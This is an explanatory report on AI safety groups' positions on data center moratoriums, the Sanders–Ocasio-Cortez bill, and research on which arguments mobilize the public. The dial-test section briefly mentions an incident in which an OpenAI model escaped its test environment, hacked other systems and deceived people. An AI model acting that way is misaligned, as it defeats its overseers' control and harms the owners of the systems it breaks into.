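Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about 20 kilowatts, a thousandth of the 20-megawatt threshold in the federal bill. MIRI's treaty would therefore cover many installations too small for neighbors to notice. It would also let people keep using current AI, so large data centers could keep running, and some might grow as owners moved scattered chips into monitored sites. Residents worried about water or electricity bills would gain little from the treaty.

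By restricting research into cheaper training methods, the treaty would also address the gap Leahy and Alfour see in a construction ban. Inspectors would monitor chip factories too, or governments would shut them down. MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter attempts by countries outside the treaty to build superintelligence.

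The treaty would let countries use targeted cyberattacks or military force against facilities developing superintelligence. They would have to exhaust the alternatives first, except in emergencies, and explain their reasons publicly. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in a 2023 opinion piece for Time. In a passage quoted by DatacenterDynamics, he urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". This was his own opinion, and the quoted passage doesn't mention the treaty's conditions.

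In a conference version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. MIRI expects the United States and China to start with smaller steps, which don't include a halt on data center construction. The two countries would track chips within their own borders, then warn each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

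MIRI has no known statement on the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Yudkowsky, who is associated with MIRI, talked to Sanders about AI before Sanders introduced the bill. On March 21, 2026, four days before the bill's announcement, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. About 200 people attended. The protest was about getting AI companies to agree to pause if their competitors did, not about data centers.

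Soares and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has its own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a note advising governments not to start with smaller steps that leave AI research running. A construction halt would probably be one of those steps, but neither Soares nor Yudkowsky is on record applying the advice to the federal bill.

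### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter also asked governments to create authorities that could track advanced AI and the large data centers used to train it, according to Fortune (2023), but it didn't ask them to stop building data centers.

In its 2024 position statement, the Future of Life Institute opposed AI that creates large-scale risks to humanity, including by concentrating power. Sanders makes a similar complaint about billionaires controlling AI. In October 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. In a poll released alongside it, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable (Fortune, 2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported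 unregulated development from 100%, so his figure probably includes people with no firm opinion.

The federal moratorium bill cites the institute's 2023 letter and 2025 statement, but the institute isn't known to have supported the bill in return.

### Organizations that work on narrower rules

ARI has done more on local data center fights than the other five organizations. On June 30, 2026, it launched the Data Center Playbook, a website with guides for voters, lawmakers, county officials and nonprofits. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Data Center Playbook for Local Advocates and Lawmakers* describes communities that won more openness, secured local benefits or avoided bad deals. ARI thinks data centers can bring jobs and tax revenue, but only if governments require transparency, make developers pay for infrastructure and secure enforceable benefits.

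ARI's position is close to that of Humans First, which also wants transparency and a say for residents. ARI would help a county negotiate with a developer, while Food & Water Watch wants to stop the project.

In July ARI published a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,000 registered voters, conducted from July 17 to 19, the weekend of the Humans First protests. According to Justice, in *New Poll*, a majority preferred strong rules on transparency, energy use and community input to a freeze on projects. The press release doesn't give the size of that majority. The result is compatible with the Heatmap survey that found majority support for a nationwide moratorium, since a voter might support a moratorium and still choose rules when offered both.

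ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in response to the poll that data centers "can bring benefits to communities" if residents can trust that the buildings won't harm their daily lives. ARI also wants the federal government to make data center companies disclose more information. It doesn't mention the federal moratorium bill in the press release, but its preference for rules suggests it would be unlikely to endorse it.

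CAIS and Encode have worked on rules for the companies that develop frontier AI. Encode and CAIS's lobbying arm both sponsored SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans. It would also have regulated what happens inside data centers, by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train such a model and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

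CAIS has a closer link to the protests than its legislative work suggests, because it supported Humans First early on. Humans First took up data centers later, so that support doesn't show that CAIS agrees with the group's position on them.

### Where the groups overlap

Policy groups can want as much as protest groups do. MIRI's governance team has described its preferred future as building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, followed by an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI activities. That makes MIRI as much in favor of a pause as PauseAI. The two differ mainly in method, since MIRI writes treaties for governments while PauseAI recruits volunteers to put pressure on them.

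The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI also all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a March 2026 statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its other signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. This shows that safety organizations will join coalitions with people who have other concerns, including some on Sanders's side of politics, though signing a declaration is a much smaller commitment than supporting a bill.

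Food & Water Watch advised Sanders's office on the federal moratorium bill and helped write New York's bill, according to WIRED. Mitch Jones, the group's policy and litigation director, told the magazine that the federal bill's focus on the dangers of AI made sense to him.

In *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, published on Food & Water Watch's own website on November 13, 2026, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) described AI development by companies like Anthropic as a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet, whereas the earlier call for a ban on superintelligence appeared in Common Dreams. Food & Water Watch, a leading opponent of data centers, has thus moved toward the pause groups' position, while no policy-focused safety organization is known to have endorsed a moratorium.

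Election campaigns have sometimes put safety advocates and Sanders on opposite sides. In North Carolina's March 2026 Democratic primary, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. Understanding AI reports that a super PAC led by Carson backed Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Wiener ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. These contests would make it harder for the two sides to work together on a bill, but they don't prove that safety groups oppose the moratorium.

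### The positions side by side

The last column gives the latest known statement that touches on data centers, including proposals to inspect them.

| Group | Main demand | Local fights | National moratorium | Form of involvement | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Treaty to pause training of more powerful AI | Suggested a protest at a data center, but opposed no named project | No statement found | None known beyond that suggestion | About June 2026 |
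| PauseAI UK | Pause on more powerful AI | No statement found | No statement found | Marched with data center opponents | About June 2026 |
| PauseAI US | Pause through a treaty | No statement found | No statement found | None known | No statement found |
| StopAI | Permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | Named data centers as possible targets for blockades | No statement found | None known | October 2024 |
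| Humans First | Government testing and approval of powerful AI | Supports community consent | Opposed | Coordinated protests in 42 states | July 2026 |
| ControlAI | Global ban on superintelligence | No statement found | Opposes a domestic construction ban | Published its position | By April 30, 2026 |
| MIRI | International agreement to halt development of superintelligence | No statement found | No statement found | None known | July 2026, on controlling chips |
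| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No statement found | No statement found | None known | March 2023, on oversight |
| CAIS | Safety rules for frontier developers | Unknown | Unknown | Helped set up and fund Humans First | Unknown |
| Encode | Laws on AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARI | Rules for AI and transparency about data centers | Helps residents and officials negotiate | Prefers rules, with no known position on the federal bill | Guides, polling and research | July 2026 |

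### Why so few support a moratorium

Policy organizations need to persuade lawmakers, many of whom would not vote for a bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Leahy and Alfour write for readers who worry about China. They accuse American AI companies of giving away strategic assets by publishing research and letting almost anyone use their models. An organization that makes this argument can't easily support a halt to American data center construction.

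But some groups that need to persuade lawmakers still take up the data center issue. Humans First lobbies the White House and made data centers the main focus of its campaign. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that focuses on AI's present effects on society, also tries to influence lawmakers and supports a federal moratorium. A conservative or security-minded audience may explain why a group rejects a national moratorium, but not why it stays silent about local fights, which are popular with voters in both parties.

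Organizations that depend on large donors, some of whom made their money in technology, might also avoid campaigning against data centers for fear of losing funding. There is no public evidence that any donor has asked for this, and CAIS is a counterexample, since it took Open Philanthropy's grants and later lent money to Humans First. PauseAI Global, which has a far smaller budget, has also avoided data center campaigns, probably more because of a shortage of staff than pressure from donors.

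An organization that hopes to win Republican votes for a narrower AI safety law also has good strategic reason to avoid the moratorium bill, which WIRED considered highly unlikely to pass. This fits ARI, which asks for disclosure rules that either party could support.

This explanation fits ControlAI less well. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote a post titled "The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here", probably about Sanders and Casar's September proposal. He was evidently willing to draw attention to a bill with poor prospects. If he meant that proposal, ControlAI probably objected to the construction ban more because of its content than its sponsor.

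The organizations probably differ mainly in their theories of change, meaning their ideas of how their work will prevent a catastrophe. ControlAI and AI Now both observe that developers move when blocked. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers moving to neighboring districts with weaker protections in response to local opposition, as when a project near Memphis moved across the state line. AI Now concludes that the country needs a national halt. Leahy and Alfour think companies would respond to a national halt by moving abroad or investing in algorithms, so they want a global ban on superintelligence.

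The groups differ because they want to prevent different harms. A national halt can protect Americans from higher electricity bills whatever other countries do, but not from a superintelligence built in another country.

This explanation fits MIRI less well, because its proposed treaty depends on controlling hardware. The federal bill would restrict exports of AI chips, which might seem like a useful first step toward such a treaty. MIRI could object that the bill would still allow training on existing chips, but it isn't known to have done so.

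## Does joining data center campaigns help or harm the case for a pause?

Joining data center campaigns could help the pause groups reach far more people, but nobody has shown that people who come to fight a data center go on to campaign for a pause. In a British experiment, reading about AI's environmental damage made people more willing to act than reading about extinction did. Critics within AI safety say an alliance could spread false claims and tie the cause to one political party. The severity of those risks depends largely on what a group says and which campaigns it joins.

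People who worry about catastrophic AI have debated this question mainly on personal blogs, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Nearly all wrote in a personal capacity, some under pseudonyms.

### Early proposals to slow AI through planning and climate rules

The idea that pause advocates should soften their message is older than the data center backlash. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, published in October 2023, Clare (2023) thought they should do this in a similar way to NIMBYs. He observed that people who block housing don't call themselves NIMBYs. They present themselves as defenders of affordable housing or the environment, and they ask for conditions that are hard to argue with.

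Commenters disagreed. One replied that successful campaigns against earlier technologies had opposed them openly. Another thought housing was a poor comparison, because construction companies are much weaker than AI companies and governments don't compete with each other over housing. This commenter preferred the example of Extinction Rebellion, which demanded net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025 and, in their view, helped make a 2050 target mainstream.

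Clare wanted to borrow the NIMBYs' style. In June 2024, freedomandutility (2024) asked in *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?* about borrowing their methods too, by using local objections to limit the number of data centers. GoodHorse413 replied the same day that the idea was "rather silly", arguing that housing restrictions raise rents and drive out poor people first, but AI companies could pay more, put computers in almost any large building, or move to another area.

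GoodHorse413 was partly wrong. A planning board can refuse a project no matter how much the developer offers, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. The point about moving projects elsewhere has held up better, since a ban in one state would probably delay frontier AI by only hours to weeks. GoodHorse413 also imagined a large movement against data centers with no movement of similar size for pausing AI, which is a fair description of the United States in 2026.

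Another forum user proposed presenting AI development as a climate problem. Climate groups have a large audience and experience lobbying for limits on polluting industries, which they could apply to large training runs. Campaigners could also hold technology companies to their public promises about sustainability. The user's cleverest argument was that a company defending its emissions would have to convince people that AI could transform the world, so advocates wouldn't need to.

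The objections were mostly political. Climate policy divides American parties, so the alliance could provoke a countermovement on the right. Climate campaigners might also notice that their new allies cared less about the climate than they did. One commenter asked whether the indirect approach would work better than openly asking for limits on compute, and the proposer didn't know. A company could also satisfy a climate campaign by training its models on solar or nuclear power, which wouldn't make superintelligence any safer.

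### What the pause groups could gain

Data center campaigns have won the kind of local victories that pause groups haven't. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. In New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate for local office endorsed by Sanders, won her primary in June after campaigning against Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center.

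*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, contrasts PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with Maldonado's campaign in a small Pennsylvania town, where a petition collected over 1,800 signatures and ended a data center project. Comparing the numbers is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the July protests against data centers probably drew only a few thousand people across 142 places. The founder's point about influence is stronger, since the petition worked and the march has not yet changed any company's plans.

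The founder thinks campaigners should begin with harms close to home and widen the argument from there. One model is the British campaign that followed the death of the teenager Molly Russell, which a coroner attributed partly to online content. That campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. Another model is California's privacy law, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data. About twenty states have copied it. The founder concedes that public pressure sometimes fails, as it has on American gun control.

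The founder expects smaller fights to produce rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that frontier AI also needs, but admits that this is the least proven part of the argument. It is especially doubtful for data centers, because a zoning rule only makes a company measure noise or report water use, while a child-safety law can make it test its product. An agency that had spent years issuing water permits would also know little about evaluating a frontier model.

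Public support can also help a restriction last. Waging Nonviolence compares the Dutch campaign in Zeewolde with Ireland, where the grid operator stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. Nobody had voted for that halt, and campaigners had no political victory to defend when it lapsed in December 2025. The Netherlands still limits data centers above 70 megawatts to two designated sites. A pause on AI development imposed without public support might end the way Ireland's halt did. But the public would have to support the pause itself, and support for limits on data centers might not carry over.

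### Adding safety clauses to local bans

In June 2026, a LessWrong user suggested that people in AI safety ally with data center opponents as well as trying to elect Alex Bores to Congress from Manhattan, as many of them were then doing. The user supported Bores but expected a new member of the minority party to achieve little. The user didn't consider a data center moratorium good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in return for some influence over its terms.

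The user imagined asking a relative, a county commissioner, to expand a planned data center ban with a clause that would stop AI companies from offering untested models in the county. In this scenario, the commissioner objects that this is a matter for the state, but the user would want the clause anyway because people would start to ask what an untested model is. A state ballot measure could include a similar clause about frontier models, and even if it failed, millions of voters would see the idea.

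Such a clause would probably achieve nothing as law. A county has no practical way to stop residents from using a chatbot over the internet, and a court might well strike the clause down. It could also hurt the people who invited the safety advocates in, because a developer could use the weak clause to challenge the whole ban, and California requires each ballot initiative to cover only one subject. Residents who mainly want their ban to survive would have good reason to refuse. No county is known to have tried it.

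Another user objected that the two sides need different things from a ban. Residents with local complaints get what they want when a developer leaves, even if the company builds in the next county. People who fear superintelligence gain nothing from the move, and they are worse off if the new location has weaker laws. The proposer answered that residents' complaints aren't only local, and that people angry about lost jobs and the power of technology companies fight data centers because that is where they have some control.

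### Why people oppose data centers

The polls mostly support the objector. Waging Nonviolence reports that when Gallup asked Americans why they opposed a local data center, the most common answers were environmental harm, such as heavy water use, noise or dirty air, and residents' lack of consent. Heatmap asked people an open-ended question about their reasons, and by Masley's reading, very few answers reflected an AI safety worldview. He concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers and shouldn't be mistaken for public demand for AI safety.

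These answers show what people think of first. Gallup asked about a building in the respondent's own area, so people naturally gave local answers. Heatmap's open question is better evidence, though Masley describes the answers without counting them. Someone who writes "water" may also fear superintelligence, and neither question measured support for a pause.

A rough answer is possible by combining two polls that this debate usually treats separately. Gallup found that 71% of American adults opposed a local data center. In the poll released with the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, 64% agreed that nobody should develop it until it is provably safe and controllable. Together these come to more than 100%, so some people must hold both views:

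71% + 64% − 100% = 35%

If both polls are accurate, at least 35% of adults hold both views, and between about half and 90% of data center opponents also hold the other view. If the two opinions were unrelated, that share would be 64%, the same as in the general public.

The polls were about five months apart, both have sampling error, and the second comes from an organization campaigning for the prohibition. Far fewer people would go to a meeting about superintelligence than would agree with a pollster. Still, a pause group that spoke at a data center protest would probably find that a large part of the crowd already agreed with it, though it would be harder to make superintelligence matter as much to them as their electricity bills.

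### Which arguments get people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial to find out which of AI's harms move people from concern to action. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund, describes a "mobilization gap" in which most people say they worry about AI but few join a campaign. The lab planned to show people different arguments and measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

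The finished trial had 3,467 participants and tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligence. According to the founder's LessWrong post, the participants were British adults and the lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterward. If each participant read one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people read each.

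On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index is best read as a ranking. A score of 100 can't mean everyone was ready to act, since most participants didn't sign the petition. For the same reason, the gap between 100 and 14 doesn't mean the environmental argument persuaded seven times as many people.

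The petition is the most encouraging detail for the pause groups because it was about regulating AI, which suggests that people can be moved by environmental harm and still act on AI itself. But regulation is a much weaker demand than a pause, and the trial wasn't limited to people fighting a data center. It also tested the arguments separately, so it can't show whether someone drawn in by the environmental argument would accept the one about extinction. Social Change Lab had itself warned that messages that work in an experiment might fail in a real campaign. The British results also may not apply to American counties.

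The lab also has ties to the climate movement. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organizing around data centers and AI. Registering the plan in advance reduces the risk of bias in the analysis, but the researchers may still have written some of the 11 arguments better than others.

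A second test had the same result on extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children performed best. In the British trial, job loss ranked well below the environment, so the order of the other harms seems to depend on the wording, the sample or recent news.

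Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction is a weak message. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find it hard to imagine exponential change, and they feel powerless when a story leaves nobody to rescue. These explanations apply more to mass campaigns than to lobbying. According to the founder's post, a ControlAI team of three persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. PauseAI needs to persuade both the public and politicians, because it thinks politicians will act only when organized voters demand it.

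The closest thing to a test of moving people from data centers to catastrophe comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. Engagious, a research firm, held two rounds in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. One sequence worked with all four groups:

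1. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy.
2. It moved to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people.
3. It ended with future catastrophe.

This suggests that a conversation can start with data centers and move to catastrophic risk, as long as something more alarming comes in between. But focus groups are small, and data centers were only one of five opening topics. Participants were also responding to a case for "safety guardrails", which could mean much less than a pause.

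People may also react well to almost any argument a researcher shows them. A reader of Masley's blog raised this about a poll in which support for data centers rose after respondents learned that the centers can recycle water. Arguments about jobs and taxes produced similar shifts, so the reader suspected that some respondents were giving the answer they thought the pollster wanted. Campaigners on either side could mistake this effect for real persuasion in their own tests.

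### Could the backlash make people dismiss AI?

Masley calls the data center backlash "neutral to somewhat negative" for AI safety, but stresses that he is unsure. One of his worries is that it leads people to think AI is useless. He divides critics into those who think AI is dangerous because it is very capable and those who think it is dangerous because it is stupid. Someone who believes a single prompt wastes a shocking amount of energy will find it hard to believe the prompt also does something powerful. Masley has met many people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was bad for the environment. He thinks they miss the easiest way to see why AI risk should be taken seriously, which is to watch how fast the models improve.

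Some opponents do talk about AI as trivial. Tania Rodríguez, who founded the Chilean water rights group Mosacat, told Time that data centers were taking local water "so people in the Global North can draw funny pictures on AI". The large American campaigns seem to take the technology more seriously. Food & Water Watch's December 2025 letter, for example, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

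Masley fears that talk of water and energy crowds out concern about extinction, but nobody seems to have measured this effect. The founder's post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. The experiments don't address the reverse effect that Masley fears.

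### Would politicians ban buildings and leave the models alone?

Masley also imagines one candidate who wants strict regulation of the AI industry to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who passed a moratorium could then claim to have dealt with AI, and the next person to propose rules for frontier models would seem to be asking for an unnecessary second law. Masley says he really doesn't know whether this will happen.

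New York's record is mixed. Governor Hochul halted large data centers in July 2026 and vetoed the accuracy-warning bill in November, which is roughly what Masley fears. But New York had already adopted a frontier AI safety law in December 2025, so the halt can't have replaced that law. Illinois passed a frontier AI law almost unanimously in July 2026, when opposition to data centers was intense across the country. According to the founder's post, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. Neither law comes close to a pause, but both regulate the models themselves.

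The threat of a moratorium might help regulation. Brad Carson of ARI, who also runs Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March that the White House was taking a risk by relying on such limited rules, because "plan B is Bernie at the moment". AI companies that fear a construction ban have a reason to accept milder laws. Safety organizations can benefit from that pressure without endorsing the ban, which may be one reason to leave the campaign to others.

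### Would safety groups have to repeat false claims?

Masley's main objection is that many popular claims about data centers are wrong, especially those about water. One widely read headline made people think a data center's daily water use had dried up nearby taps, but the story was about the building's construction. He argues that AI safety advocates already ask the public to accept some strange predictions, so they especially need to avoid misleading people about simple facts. Recruiting with bad statistics will also attract people who don't check them.

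He remembers a panelist at a 2025 event asking whether effective altruists were just hopping on the AI bandwagon. It was the most painful thing he heard that year, because he had worried about AI since 2016 and put up with a lot of scorn for it. He corrects false claims partly to show that the case for AI safety is separate from the general anger at AI.

This is a warning about what could happen. No senior person in AI safety or effective altruism has ever asked Masley to keep quiet in order to slow AI down, and most of the people he knows in the field will explain the problem with the water claims if asked. He also knows of no AI safety group that uses the misleading statistics. One possible exception is PauseAI Global's environmental page, which probably exaggerates data centers' carbon emissions. An error on an old page is much less serious than knowingly using a false number, but it shows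 how easily a group can pick up exaggerated claims from its allies.

A group can avoid this by choosing its arguments. Complaints about shell companies and nondisclosure agreements are well documented, and a pause group could support residents on those grounds without mentioning water. It would still share a platform with people who make the claims it rejects, and correcting them in public could end the alliance. Masley suggests that safety advocates treat data center opponents as intelligent friends who have got one question wrong, rather than shun them. He also admits that he may have talked himself into the argument because it lets him keep both his causes.

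### Would the cause become partisan?

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that most people would see a data center bill as an environmental measure, whatever Sanders intended. Allies of the technology industry such as David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, could then cite it as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism "dressed up in safety language", which would hurt later proposals to control compute. The author, who shares Sanders's fear of extinction and wants a treaty banning superintelligence, would rather teach legislators about AI-designed bioweapons and threats to nuclear deterrence.

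Ideally, the author would like the bill to make a pause respectable in Washington and then fail. A safety group that accepted this reasoning could praise the bill's warnings without lobbying for it to pass, though that position would be hard to explain to the residents campaigning for the bill.

People who followed the bill disagreed about what Sanders was emphasizing. The LessWrong author praised his video announcement for focusing on the right things, including extinction. A reader commenting on Nat Purser's essay in Asterisk objected that the bill opens with quotations about job loss and existential risk. Purser replied that she had deliberately used the public statement, which put electricity costs, the environment and jobs first. If Sanders, who had talked to Hinton and Yudkowsky, couldn't make extinction the obvious subject of his own bill, a small group like PauseAI US would have even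 less control over how people understood it.

Partisanship is much less of a concern in local campaigns. In Gallup's survey, majorities in every party group opposed a local data center. A conservative group coordinated the July protests, and Texas's Republican governor paused new projects. A pause group could support residents in a Republican county without endorsing Sanders's bill, and it would meet people whom a march in London or San Francisco would not reach.
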